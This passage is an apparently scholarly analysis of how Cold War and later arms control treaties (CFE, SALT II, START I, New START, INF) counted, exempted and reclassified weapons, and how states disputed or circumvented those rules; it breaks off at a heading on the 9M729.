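The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification of Specific Models or Versions* let states remove seven models of combat-capable trainer from the count: the Su-15U, Su-17U, MiG-15U, MiG-21U, MiG-23U, MiG-25U and UIL-28. The treaty does not define "combat-capable trainer". Negotiators started from the general idea of a two-seat version of a single-seat aircraft, then bargained over which models to include. They made the list final, so no later trainer could be added, however limited its combat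 capability.

All seven trainer models eligible for disarming were Warsaw Pact aircraft. NATO air forces trained on two-seat versions of modern aircraft such as the F-16, which were fully capable of combat, and thought these too valuable to disarm. The eligible trainers were versions of older aircraft, so their owners gave up less by disarming them.

Each state could remove up to 550 aircraft in this way, of which no more than 130 could be MiG-25Us, and had 40 months to do so. An aircraft counted until its owner had certified it as unarmed. The owner had to remove more than from a helicopter:

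- weapon mounts and launchers
- the panels and units for selecting, arming and firing weapons
- aiming and guidance equipment, unless it was also part of the navigation or flight controls
- electronic warfare and reconnaissance systems, with their antennas

The owner also had to remove the wiring or, where that was impractical, cut out the accessible sections. The aircraft could then no longer use any weapons, whereas a recategorised helicopter lost only its guided ones. The rules on advance notice, certification and ambiguities were much the same for both.

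### Tanks as bulldozers

States could also convert some tanks and carriers into civilian machines, an option supported mainly by the Soviet Union. Six types of tank (the T-54, T-55, T-62, T-64, T-72 and Leopard 1) were eligible, as were the BMP-1, BTR-60 and OT-64. The 14 permitted uses included bulldozers, cranes, fire engines and vehicles for crushing minerals. The Joint Consultative Group could change either list as a minor technical matter.

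A state could convert 5.7 per cent of the maximum tank holdings it had notified at signature, up to 750 tanks, and 15 per cent of its notified maximum for armoured combat vehicles, up to 3,000 vehicles. If the percentage for either type came to less than 150, the state could still convert 150. A state that had notified 2,000 tanks could therefore convert 150 rather than 114, and one that had notified 5,000 could convert 285.

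An owner converting a vehicle first had to disable it as a weapon. For a tank, this meant removing the turret, disabling the breech, cutting the gun barrel in two and severing one of the pivots that hold the gun. The owner also had to cut away the front part of the hull roof, together with the upper part of the front and side armour. An owner scrapping a tank by cutting it up also had to cut out the parts of the hull around the final drives, which carry power to the tracks. A converted tank could keep these parts because it still needed to drive, for example as a bulldozer.

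States stopped counting the vehicle as soon as the cutting was finished, even if nobody had yet fitted a crane or a dozer blade. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction*, another American document, explains that the Soviet Union argued for this so that it could meet the 40-month deadline more easily. States still had to report half-finished vehicles and destroy any they decided not to finish converting.

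Inspectors could watch the first round of cutting, with no quota on these inspections, but they could not watch the final conversion. They could examine the finished vehicles, although each state had to accept only ten such inspections a year. A state that converted its full allowance would have had 3,750 of these vehicles. Several of the permitted types, such as bulldozers and casualty evacuation vehicles, would be useful to an army, but the negotiators agreed that the vehicles were for civilians, and the protocol bars them from service with conventional armed forces.

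### How hard each change was to reverse

The protocols do not estimate the cost of undoing a change, so the last column below is inferred from what the owner would have to replace.

| Equipment | Change | How others could check | Cap for each state | To reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-LB | Left-hand seats out, racks welded in | Look in through open doors | None | Cut the welds and refit the seats |
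| Multi-purpose helicopter | Guided-weapon mounts, aiming systems and wiring removed | Inspect at certification and on later visits | None | Refit and rewire the missile systems |
| Mi-24R and Mi-24K | No weapons removed | Inspect the interior on visits | 100, Soviet Union only | Replace the special equipment |
| Combat-capable trainer | All weapon, electronic warfare and reconnaissance systems removed | Inspect at certification and on later visits | 550 | Refit and rewire nearly all combat systems |
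| Tank converted to civilian use | Turret and gun removed, hull armour cut away | Watch the cutting; up to ten inspections a year of finished vehicles | 750, or less for smaller forces | Rebuild the hull and fit a new turret and gun |

The MT-LB procedure was among the easiest to reverse, yet it covered far more equipment than any of the others could in one country. To turn an MT-LB into a look-alike, its owner had to remove the seats on one side and do some welding. By contrast, converting a BTR-60, also a troop carrier, into a fire engine meant cutting off the roof over the troop compartment and at least the top 300 millimetres of the armour around it.

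The difference makes more sense as a bargain than as a technical judgement. The Soviet army needed its MT-LB gun tractors and would presumably never have agreed to cut thousands of them open. A state that offered a BTR-60 for conversion, however, had already decided its army could do without it. NATO could accept a weak alteration to the MT-LB or risk having no agreed rule for it. The resulting rule counted 1,300 of the vehicles and left the other 8,900 open to at least some inspection.

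The protocol does not require a state to destroy the missile aiming systems it removes from helicopters. These systems are expensive and need trained technicians, but a state that kept the parts could put them back. Serial numbers and repeated internal inspections were therefore more important for helicopters than for tanks with their hulls cut open.

### Ambulances and undeclared look-alikes

The later complaints about armoured vehicles mostly concerned how states labelled and reported them. Ambulances were a particular problem because they do not count against the ceilings and are not look-alikes, so the special right to have a look-alike's doors opened does not cover them. An inspector who doubted that a vehicle was an ambulance could ask for clarification and record the ambiguity, but could not insist on seeing inside.

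Russia left more than 180 armoured combat vehicles out of its July 1997 data by marking them as ambulances, according to a US compliance report sent to Congress in June 1998. Boese's *CFE Compliance Report Issued; Treaty Adaptation Talks Continue* summarises its findings for the Arms Control Association. The administration concluded that the compliance problems it found, involving Russia and four other countries, were not "militarily significant". The supposed ambulances amounted to about 0.6 per cent of the armoured combat vehicles allowed to one group of states.

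The dispute was still open more than a decade later. The U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) repeats the complaint about ambulances and adds that Russia failed to declare some look-alikes. It also makes a more serious complaint, that Russia had reported some infantry fighting vehicles as look-alikes when they should have counted under the treaty, and later stopped reporting them at all. Armenia, it says, had apparently not declared all its look-alikes based on the MT-LBu, a larger relative of the MT-LB.

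The 2011 report refers readers to earlier editions for details of these complaints, and Boese gives no Russian reply about the ambulances, so the American case is much clearer than Russia's answer. Russia may have had a defence, for instance that the vehicles did carry the wounded.

None of the 11 complaints against Russia in the 2011 report concerned a rearmed helicopter or trainer. This is weak evidence that those procedures worked, because Russia had refused all inspections since December 2007. The refusal also stopped other states from checking whether Russia's MT-LBs still had their racks.

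## Moving equipment to exempt forces or beyond the treaty area

Turning an MT-LB into a look-alike required a workshop to take out seats and weld in racks, but a government could also lower its count by ordering equipment transferred. If it gave a tank to a force that it considered exempt, or sent it east of the Urals by rail, the tank kept its weight, tracks and gun but might no longer count. The Soviet Union did both on a large scale before it signed the CFE Treaty, and the resulting dispute delayed ratification by about seven months.

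### Everything counts unless an exception applies

Under the treaty's main counting rule, in Article III, all equipment of the five limited kinds in the treaty area counts against the ceilings unless one of the seven exceptions applies. According to the US government's analysis of *Article III*, a state that leaves a tank out of its total has to show that an exception covers it.

The state must also use the exception in line with its "normal practices". The American analysis gives the example of a state that for years before the treaty kept about 50 tanks purely for research, and then declares 500. Other states could treat the increase as inconsistent with its normal practices, and therefore prohibited, even if all 500 tanks were on a test range.

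This test compares a state's exempt equipment with what it had in 1990, so nobody has to prove what a particular tank is for. It also favours states that already had a lot of exempt equipment then. The treaty sets no figure for how much growth is too much, and a state with unusually high numbers only has to explain them if asked.

Czechoslovakia tested the rule almost at once by listing slightly more than 5,500 items as awaiting export, more than the 5,095 the treaty would let it keep. James Baker, the US Secretary of State, described the case in written answers to senators, printed as *Additional Questions Asked by Senator Biden on the March Hearing*. The United States knew of firm contracts only with Syria, and several governments doubted that exports on this scale were normal for Czechoslovakia. The Czechoslovak government replied that it needed the money and would rather sell the equipment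 than scrap it. Other governments privately pressed it to revise its data and hoped to avoid a formal complaint.

### Three divisions join the navy

On 18 November 1990, the day before the signing, delegates laid out books of military data in the Hofburg Palace in Vienna. According to *From Treaty Signature to Ratification*, an official American history, the Soviet books showed that the high command had reassigned three motor rifle divisions to the navy. The navy now had tanks in its naval infantry and in a new organisation, the coastal defence forces.

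When it signed the treaty, the Soviet Union left more than 6,000 items out of its count. They belonged to the two naval forces, the Strategic Rocket Forces (which operate land-based nuclear missiles), civil defence and internal security units, and DOSAAF, an organisation that gave civilians military training. In February 1991 the Soviet government accepted that DOSAAF's equipment and the internal security units' tanks and artillery counted. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments*, it still excluded almost 5,500 items.

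| Force | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Result in June 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | Capped, with equal cuts elsewhere |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | Capped, with equal cuts elsewhere |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | Capped, but exempt from the ceilings |
| Civil defence | 0 | 18 | 0 | Counted |

The Soviet negotiators relied mainly on the mandate for the talks, which the two alliances had agreed in January 1989 and which excluded naval forces. They argued that the disputed divisions were outside the treaty because they now belonged to the navy. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, suggested that a future treaty on naval forces might cover them.

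The other 21 signatories rejected this. An American paper printed with the *Statement of Ambassador R. James Woolsey*, the chief US negotiator, replies that the treaty's text governs and that Article III has no exception for naval equipment. Soviet negotiators had never asked for one. The paper adds that the mandate covered equipment permanently based on land, and that "naval forces" meant forces operating mainly at sea. A tank is equally dangerous in a land war under naval or army command.

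The American reading fits the text much better. It also fits the history of the talks. The negotiators had agreed that naval infantry would be open only to challenge inspections, and they would hardly have discussed how to inspect it if the treaty did not cover it. That agreement also made the transfer more attractive, because a host can refuse challenge inspections.

Baker told the senators that if the Soviet argument had succeeded, the limits would have become "virtually meaningless", because any state could have moved equipment to an organisation that it did not consider part of its conventional armed forces.

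The other signatories could not outvote the Soviet Union in the Joint Consultative Group, but they could refuse to bring the treaty into force. Ronald Lehman, who headed the US arms control agency, told senators in March 1991 that all land-based equipment counted "regardless of service subordination". The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFI Treaty* (1991) records him warning that the administration would not submit the treaty to the Senate until the Soviet Union met its obligations. NATO also froze substantive talks on troop numbers. Senator Joseph Biden, who chaired the hearing, noted that even START could not be finished until the two governments resolved the dispute.

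### The settlement of June 1991

In May 1991 President Gorbachev sent Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, to Washington with new proposals. President Bush met him for about 15 minutes and restated the Western position (Popadiuk 1991, *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Popadiuk on the President's Meeting*). In Lisbon on 1 June, US Secretary of State James Baker and the Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, agreed on the outline of a settlement.

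All 22 signatories then met in Vienna on 14 June. One official American history places this meeting in The Hague on 18 June, but the Soviet text is dated Vienna, 14 June, and a British minister gave Parliament the same date and place (Hansard, 1991).

The Soviet Union's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) let the navy keep its tanks but required the combined total for the navy and other Soviet forces to stay within the ordinary limits, which for tanks meant 13,150. The Soviet Union therefore promised to reduce its equipment by a further 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, exactly the numbers that the two naval forces had held at signature. These numbers also became caps on what the two forces could hold. If the navy later gave up 100 tanks, the army could have 100 more.

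The additional reductions came to 3,738 items, but the terms were softer than that figure suggests:

- The Soviet Union only had to modify 753 MT-LBs into look-alikes.
- It could withdraw 1,492 items from the treaty area, provided that it destroyed or converted the same number beyond the Urals, where other states had no right to inspect the work.
- It had to destroy or convert the remaining 1,493 inside the area, under the treaty's usual procedures.

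The last two numbers differ by one because the Soviet Union had promised to deal with half of the 933 tanks inside the area. American lawyers pointed out that half was 466.5. The Soviet negotiators said destroying half a tank would be "absurd" and agreed to 467.

The 1,701 personnel carriers of the Strategic Rocket Forces did not count toward the ceilings. They were used to guard missile bases, so the other states agreed to treat them as internal security equipment. In return, the Soviet Union capped their number and promised not to give the rocket forces any other type of limited equipment. The 18 civil defence vehicles had no such exception, so they did count.

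Coastal defence and naval infantry units remained open only to challenge inspections. The Soviet Union promised "effective verification" of their equipment. Its negotiators reserved the right to refuse inspections in exceptional cases involving national security, but accepted that systematic refusals would break this promise.

Section VI of the statement was the most useful part for later disputes because it stopped states from exempting a tank just by changing who commanded it. It applied the ceilings to all land-based equipment in the limited categories, "irrespective of assignment", unless the statement, the treaty or the declaration on naval aircraft specifically exempted it.

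The wording allowed each side to keep its own reading of Article III. The drafters devised the phrase "in the Treaty-limited categories" to refer to equipment without saying whether the treaty limited it. The Soviet Union took on its obligations "outside the framework of the Treaty", so it could still maintain that the treaty had never covered its naval tanks, while the other states could maintain that it always had. Those states made 21 identical statements accepting the Soviet statement as a basis for ratification, and all the statements were legally binding.

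Breaching the Soviet statement would not automatically have breached the treaty, although it could have justified withdrawal. The Joint Consultative Group could discuss either kind of breach. The ambiguity probably mattered little in practice, because the numbers and the rule in Section VI did not depend on whose reading was right. The Soviet Union kept 1,701 uncounted carriers and easier inspection terms for its naval units, but did not gain the thousands of additional weapons its original claim would have allowed.

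### Exemptions with a cap

The negotiators had foreseen a similar problem with aircraft. The Soviet navy had many combat aircraft that flew from land bases, and the Soviet Union regarded them as equivalent to the aircraft on NATO's carriers. NATO refused to limit carrier aircraft because this would have meant accepting naval arms control. In October 1990, a month before the signing, the two sides agreed to leave both kinds out of the treaty.

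A separate declaration capped exempt land-based naval aircraft at 430 for each group of states and 400 for any one state. *Inspections and Verification*, part of the Senate committee's report on the treaty, explains that the cap was meant to keep the Soviet Union from moving aircraft from its air force to its navy. The treaty allowed the Soviet Union 5,150 combat aircraft, so the exemption could add at most about 8 per cent to that number. Unlike the later settlement on naval tanks, which was legally binding, the declaration was only a political commitment.

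The exception for internal security forces covers only armoured combat vehicles and multi-purpose attack helicopters, because border guards and interior troops may need armoured vehicles to carry people but have much less need for howitzers. Tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and specialised attack helicopters count towards the treaty's limits no matter who holds them. Each state can exempt at most 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles, and any beyond that count as usual.

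The cap of 1,000 does not apply to personnel carriers, so a state could try to move large numbers of them to its interior ministry. Other states could object that this was not the state's normal practice, but they would find it harder to check on the vehicles after the move, because internal security forces, like naval forces, are open only to challenge inspections.

Stanislav Lunev, a former Soviet military intelligence officer, claimed in *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* (1995) that Moiseyev had been advised by his American counterpart to put the disputed divisions under the interior ministry. Lunev added that interior troops later held thousands of exempt tanks, carriers, guns and helicopters. The official documents contradict much of this. Tanks and guns do not qualify for the exception, and the June settlement set caps for the disputed forces as part of the navy.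 The claim about carriers is more plausible, but it rests on Lunev's word.

### Beyond the Urals

The treaty area ended at the Ural Mountains, so a Soviet tank stopped counting toward the treaty's limits once it had crossed them. But each state's duty to destroy equipment depended on what it held in the area at signature or at entry into force, whichever was higher. Equipment moved out of the area therefore still added to that duty unless it had left before the treaty was signed on 19 November 1990.

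The figures for the area fell sharply before the signing. The pledge in the last column came seven months after it.

| | Held in July 1988 | Held in November 1990 | Moved beyond the Urals | Pledged for elimination there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 20,694 | 16,400 | 6,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 29,348 | 15,900 | 1,500 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 13,828 | 25,000 | 7,000 |

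Holdings in the three categories fell by almost 78,000 items. Baker reported a Soviet figure of 57,300 items moved east, though senators spoke of 75,000. The Soviet government said it had also destroyed 10,900 items in the treaty area and modified 8,900 MT-LBs into look-alikes. The three Soviet figures add up to 77,100, which accounts for nearly the whole fall.

About half the tanks and most of the armoured vehicles went to units in the eastern Soviet Union, while most of the artillery went into storage. The administration estimated that the Soviet Union would have had to destroy about 100,000 items if the 1988 forces had still been in place when the treaty was signed. The actual figure was roughly 36,000, including the equipment covered by the agreements of June 1991.

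The transfers also reduced the number of inspections. Many units gave up all their limited equipment, so the number of Soviet units and sites that counted towards the inspection quota fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000. In the first 120 days of the treaty, each state had to accept inspections equal to 20 per cent of this number. For the Soviet Union, that meant about 180 inspections instead of 300.

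On the day of the naval settlement, the Soviet representative also pledged that his country would destroy or convert at least 14,500 items of equipment beyond the Urals between 1991 and 1995 (*Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1991). This was about a quarter of the number moved there. The Soviet Union could choose any treaty-limited equipment east of the Urals, including weapons that had been there for decades, so it did not have to give up its newer tanks.

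He also promised that the Soviet Union would not use the transferred equipment to create a strategic reserve or store it in complete sets for military units, since stored sets would be quicker to send back west. Other states would receive advance notice of the destruction and "sufficient visible evidence" of it, which in practice meant evidence that satellites could see, but they had no right to inspect the sites. The pledge was politically but not legally binding.

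Russia took over the pledge and was slow to carry it out. The official American history *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* reports little activity in 1992 and 1993, a slight increase in 1994, and a low rate after that. Six weeks before the 31 December 1995 deadline, General Dmitri Kharchenko told the Joint Consultative Group that Russia could not afford to finish on time. He asked for three more years and argued that the equipment was no threat because weather and neglect had made it useless.

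The group did not agree to this request, but the parties accepted new terms at a review conference in May 1996. Russia got about five more years, promising to finish by 2000 and to provide documents as proof. It would also display weathered tanks and armoured vehicles with their hatches and engine covers open, and foreign experts could examine them at their own expense before Russia scrapped them.

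### Evasion or lawful withdrawal

The treaty did not forbid the Soviet Union to move equipment before signing, and Western governments said so. According to Hansard, Douglas Hogg, a British foreign office minister, told Parliament in March 1991 that the stockpile was "not illegal under the treaty", though he considered it potentially threatening. Lehman also saw no violation but questioned whether the transfers were in the spirit of the talks.

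The Soviet Union had other reasons to withdraw equipment. Gorbachev announced large cuts in December 1988, three months before the negotiations opened, and the new governments of Eastern Europe wanted Soviet troops to leave. The move was not secret. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze gave Baker detailed figures in a letter of 13 October 1990, more than a month before the signing.

These reasons do not fully explain the scale of the transfers. Gorbachev had promised to cut Soviet forces in the area by 10,000 tanks and 8,500 artillery pieces. Tank numbers actually fell by about twice the promised amount, and artillery numbers by more than three times. Soviet holdings in the three ground categories also fell by more than 11,000 items between August and mid-November 1990, when the treaty was close to completion. The general staff almost certainly understood that each item it moved in those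 months was one fewer that it would have to destroy.

The United States also moved equipment out of Europe before the signing, including 836 tanks for the Gulf War. It agreed to count those tanks as still in Europe when calculating how many NATO had to eliminate. The Soviet Union would have given up much more by making a similar concession, but the US example shows that a state could withdraw equipment for a good reason without reducing its obligations.

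The case that the Soviet Union evaded the treaty is strongest for equipment that was still in the treaty area at signature on 19 November, because the Soviet declaration should have included it. The acting director of the CIA testified that some weapons reached their destinations east of the Urals a month or so after signature, and that others the Soviet Union had reported as eliminated were still in the treaty area.

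The amount of undeclared equipment remained in dispute. In additional views attached to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report, one senator put it at 18,000 items and called the Soviet data fraudulent. Adding them would have nearly doubled the Soviet reduction obligation, from 19,670 to 37,670. But the Woolsey testimony that the senator quotes supports only a few thousand. A Congressional Budget Office memorandum, printed with Woolsey's statement, reports that the gap between American estimates and Soviet declarations had shrunk to less than 2,000 to 3,000 weapons within three months.

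Most of the 57,300 items therefore left lawfully, although the Soviet Union probably moved many of them to avoid destroying them. Biden suggested at a July hearing, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991), that this might be the treaty's biggest flaw. The negotiators could have removed the incentive by basing reductions on what each state held when the talks opened in March 1989. The Soviet Union would have had little reason to agree, since it would have had to destroy far more equipment.

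The transfers did less damage to the treaty's other aim, preventing a surprise attack. According to the budget office's memorandum, the equipment would have had to travel more than 1,500 miles to reach NATO's eastern border, and it would have needed maintenance in a region with few Soviet units to do the work.

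## How missile treaties told new types from old and long range from short

The CFE Treaty's type rule stopped states from renaming tanks and personnel carriers to keep them out of the count. SALT II gave states the opposite incentive, to present new missiles as old ones. It let the United States and the Soviet Union modernise their existing intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), but each could test and deploy only one new type. A government that wanted two new missiles could use its allowance on the first and present the second as an improved version of an existing one.

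A limit on new missiles needs a rule for when a modified missile counts as new. Solid fuel ages, and engineers replace guidance computers and warheads, so neither side could maintain its force if every replacement made a new missile. But if no replacement counted, a state could change every part in turn and end up with a completely different missile under the old name. President Carter's negotiators first tried to ban almost all modifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), but the Pentagon had planned improvements of its own and opposed the idea, as did Moscow.

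### SALT II's 5 per cent

The two sides agreed on the substance of a compromise in 1978. SALT II, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), compared each missile with the ICBMs that had flown by 1 May 1979. A missile was a new type if it had a different number of stages, a different kind of fuel (liquid or solid) in any stage, or "a difference in excess of five percent" in length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Smaller differences would have been hard to detect from photographs and by remote monitoring.

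Throw-weight is the weight of what a missile carries towards its targets: the re-entry vehicles, the device that aims and releases them (often called a bus), and decoys or other aids for getting past defences. A missile with spare throw-weight can carry more or heavier warheads, so throw-weight was probably the most important of the four measurements. It was also among the hardest for a rival to check. Analysts could estimate length and diameter from photographs, but they had to work out throw-weight from the missile's flight and from telemetry, the performance data a test missile radios to the ground.

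The treaty also stopped a state from using its allowance of one new type to develop several different missiles. Every missile of the new type had to have the same stages and fuel as the first one launched. After the 25th launch or the last launch before deployment, whichever came first, the four measurements had to stay within 5 per cent of the values reached by then.

Late in the talks, the Soviet delegation suggested that the margins should apply only to increases. American analysts suspected that it wanted the rule to allow a new, smaller missile. The final text covers both increases and decreases, but it lets a state fly an old missile with fewer re-entry vehicles or decoys even if the weight falls by more than 5 per cent.

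### The SS-25 and its supposed ancestor

In October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing a ten-warhead missile, the SS-24, and told the United States that this was its one new type. On 8 February 1983 it tested another missile, the SS-25, from the same test site. The SS-25 was a small solid-fuel missile with a single warhead, and a truck could carry and launch it.

When the United States asked about the second missile, the Soviet Union replied that it was a modernised SS-13. Soviet forces had deployed only 60 SS-13s, in the late 1960s, after trouble with the motor and guidance. Both missiles had three solid-fuel stages, so the claim passed the first two tests. The Soviet news agency Tass repeated the claim in June 1985, saying that "there exists no second new type", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

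The American case rested mainly on throw-weight. The US arms control agency estimated that the SS-25 had 50 per cent more throw-weight than the SS-13, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one.

If the American estimate for the SS-13 is scaled to 100 units, the estimate for the SS-25 was 150 and the SALT II limit was 105. If only the SS-13 estimate was wrong, its true figure had to be at least 143 for the Soviet claim to hold. If both estimates were wrong, smaller errors would be enough. For example, if the true figures were 120 for the SS-13 and 125 for the SS-25, the difference would be just over 4 per cent and the SS-25 would be legal.

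Washington had trouble ruling out errors of that size because it never obtained complete data on the launch-weight or throw-weight of its baseline, the SS-13. That missile first flew in 1965, when American surveillance was much weaker. Only the SS-25 had a bus, and SALT II counts the weight of a bus even when it aims a single warhead, so some of the increase may have come from the bus.

The Soviet Union could have settled the question by publishing its figures, but it kept them secret and encoded much of the SS-25's telemetry. SALT II prohibited encoding only where it impeded verification, and American negotiators conceded that deciding when it did so was a "judgment call". Ralph Earle, who led the US team at the end of the talks, thought the Soviets had encoded more once the United States made clear it would not ratify the treaty.

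American officials grew more confident as the tests continued. In March 1983 President Reagan said it was difficult to have "hard and fast evidence" of a violation, and the report he sent to Congress in January 1984 called the SS-25 only a probable second new type. The White House directive *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) dropped the "probable", citing two years of tests. Because the United States had never ratified SALT II, the directive described the violation as a breach of a political commitment.

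The directive also charged that the SS-25 broke another rule, even if the Soviet claim about the SS-13 were true. On an existing type with one warhead and a bus, the re-entry vehicle had to make up at least half the throw-weight, so that the owner couldn't quietly add more warheads. American intelligence reportedly estimated the SS-25's share at 40 to 50 per cent. Soviet officials said the share was over half, and implied that they had tested the missile with a lighter instrument package in place of the re-entry vehicle.

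This second charge had little military importance. If a missile has a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms and carries a 450-kilogram re-entry vehicle, adding a second leaves 100 kilograms for the bus and everything else. The Federation of American Scientists doubted that the SS-25 could carry even one more warhead. It also argued that there was no violation without proof of a difference above 5 per cent, and that the United States should have named the Soviet missiles eligible for modernisation.

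Miller's *SALT Shakers* (1985) describes the case as a dispute about unclear evidence under a clear treaty. Better evidence came when the Soviet Union declared its missile data for START, listing a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25, or two-thirds more. The comparison is not exact because START had its own rules for measuring throw-weight, but the gap is so far beyond a 5 per cent margin that the Americans were very probably right.

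By then it made no practical difference, because the Soviet Union had deployed 72 SS-25s by June 1986, according to the US defence secretary, and Reagan had just cited the missile among his reasons for abandoning SALT II's limits. START later listed the SS-13 and the SS-25 as separate existing types, so the Soviet Union kept its second new missile.

### Shared data and a longer list in START I

START I generally allowed new types of missile, except for the heaviest ICBMs, but classifying a missile as a new type affected how many warheads it added to the count. A missile of an existing type counted as the number of warheads fixed in the treaty's data, while one of a new type counted as at least the largest number of re-entry vehicles with which that type had flown.

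For some new types, including those with a single warhead, START also set a minimum warhead count based on capacity. The parties took 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight, divided it by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle, and rounded down. A new missile with a throw-weight of 1,250 kilograms and one 200-kilogram re-entry vehicle would count as carrying two warheads, because 500 divided by 200 is 2.5. SALT II would have prohibited an existing type with that much spare capacity, whereas START allowed it in a new type but counted the extra warhead.

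The State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex* classes a missile as new if it differs from every type already declared in at least one of these ways:

- the number of stages
- the type of propellant in any stage
- launch weight, "by ten percent or more"
- length of the first stage, or of the assembled missile without its front section, "by ten percent or more"
- diameter of the first stage, "by five percent or more"
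- throw-weight, "by an increase of 21 percent or more", if the length of the first stage also changes by at least 5 per cent

The last test pairs a number that analysts have to calculate with one that an inspector can measure, probably so that disagreement over throw-weight alone could not turn an old missile into a new type. This left a sizeable gap. A state could put better fuel in a casing of the same size and raise the throw-weight by 30 per cent, and the missile would still count as an existing type if its launch weight stayed within the margin.

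The larger change was that each side now declared the dimensions and weights of its missiles, showed the missiles to the other side and let inspectors measure them. With limited exceptions, both also had to share flight telemetry. An American analyst classifying a new Soviet missile would have had Soviet figures for it and its predecessor, and flight data to check them against.

The State Department's *Throw-weight Protocol* prevented states from testing a new type of missile with a light load and adding weight later, which would have made the shared data less useful. The greatest throw-weight shown in tests had to be at least what the missile was calculated to be able to deliver to 11,000 kilometres, or 9,500 for a submarine-launched missile. The first seven flights did not count unless the throw-weight on one of them exceeded that of the later flights by more than 20 per cent or 250 kilograms,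 whichever was less. This let engineers experiment in early flights but not hide a much larger capacity.

### New START and the 3 per cent margin

New START dropped launch weight and throw-weight from the definition of a new type. It kept the number of stages, the type of fuel, the diameter of the first stage, and the length of either the first stage or the missile without its front section. A difference of "more than three percent" in length or diameter made a missile a new type.

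The New START margin was based on the accuracy of the inspectors' measuring equipment. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, explains that inspectors treated a missile as matching its declared size if their measurement was within 3 per cent of it. With a smaller margin, some existing missiles would have counted as new types because of measurement error.

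Much less depended on the 3 per cent margin than on START's, though it looks stricter. Either side could deploy as many new types as it liked within the overall ceilings, and inspectors counted the re-entry vehicles actually on a missile, so nobody needed to estimate them from throw-weight. Each side had to declare and exhibit a new type, which was exempt from the deployment limits only as a prototype, with no more than 20 launches and no deployed launchers.

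The parties also exchanged less telemetry than under START. New START required both sides to share data on an equal number of launches, up to five a year each. According to the Arms Control Association, the extensive sharing under START was no longer necessary because New START did not limit new types of missile.

### One missile under all three rules

The table compares a hypothetical new missile with its predecessor, which is the closest existing type under each treaty. The new missile has a first stage 32 centimetres longer and improved fuel.

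| Feature | Old | Modified | Change | SALT II | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages and fuel | 3, solid | 3, solid | None | Same | Same | Same |
| Launch weight | 50 t | 53 t | 6% | New | Same | Not used |
| Whole length | 20.00 m | 20.32 m | 1.6% | Same | Not used | Not used |
| Length without front section | 17.00 m | 17.32 m | 1.9% | Not used | Same | Same |
| First-stage length | 8.00 m | 8.32 m | 4% | Not used | Same | New |
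| First-stage diameter | 1.80 m | 1.80 m | None | Same | Same | Same |
| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 1,250 kg | 25% | New | Same | Not used |
| Result | | | | New type | Existing type | New type |

Under SALT II, the owner could not test this missile if it had already used its allowance for new types. Under START I, the missile remains an existing type, because an increase in throw-weight makes a missile new only if the length of the first stage also changes by at least 5 per cent. Lengthening the first stage by another eight centimetres, to 8.40 metres, would make the missile a new type. Under New START, the owner may deploy a new type after declaring it and showing it to the other side.

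### The 5,500-kilometre line

SALT II defined an ICBM as having a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. START and New START kept the same threshold.

In 1987 the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty made the same 5,500-kilometre line the upper limit of a ban. It prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether ballistic or cruise, nuclear or conventional. A ground-launched ballistic missile with a longer range was still legal but counted as an ICBM.

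A missile's range depends partly on its load and its number of stages, so one design can fall on either side of the line. This had already worried the SALT II negotiators. The Soviet SS-20, an intermediate-range missile, used the first two stages of the three-stage SS-16, and Soviet crews might have turned SS-20s into ICBMs in a crisis by adding the third stage. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, and specifically not to build its third stage.

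In May 2012 Russia fired an RS-26 missile about 5,800 kilometres, from Plesetsk in the north-west to the Kamchatka peninsula. In later tests it flew the missile only about 2,000 kilometres, from Kapustin Yar to Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. Critics suspected that Russia was developing an intermediate-range missile and had used one long flight, perhaps with a light load, so that it would legally count as an ICBM.

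Russia maintained that the RS-26 was an ICBM and therefore outside the INF ban. The Obama administration accepted this and did not accuse Russia of a violation over the missile. Their position was consistent with the INF Treaty, which defined the range of a new ballistic missile as the longest distance it had flown in a test. A single flight beyond 5,500 kilometres therefore put the missile outside the ban, even if many shorter flights followed.

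Schneider (2026), an American critic of Russia's compliance record, accuses Russia of both violating and circumventing the INF Treaty. Circumvention is the better word for the RS-26, if the suspicion about its purpose was right. In November 2024, after the treaty had ended, Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with an intermediate-range missile called Oreshnik. The Pentagon said the missile's design came from the RS-26. This shows that the design could be used for an intermediate-range missile, though it doesn't prove what Russia intended in 2012.

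### The disputed range of the 9M729

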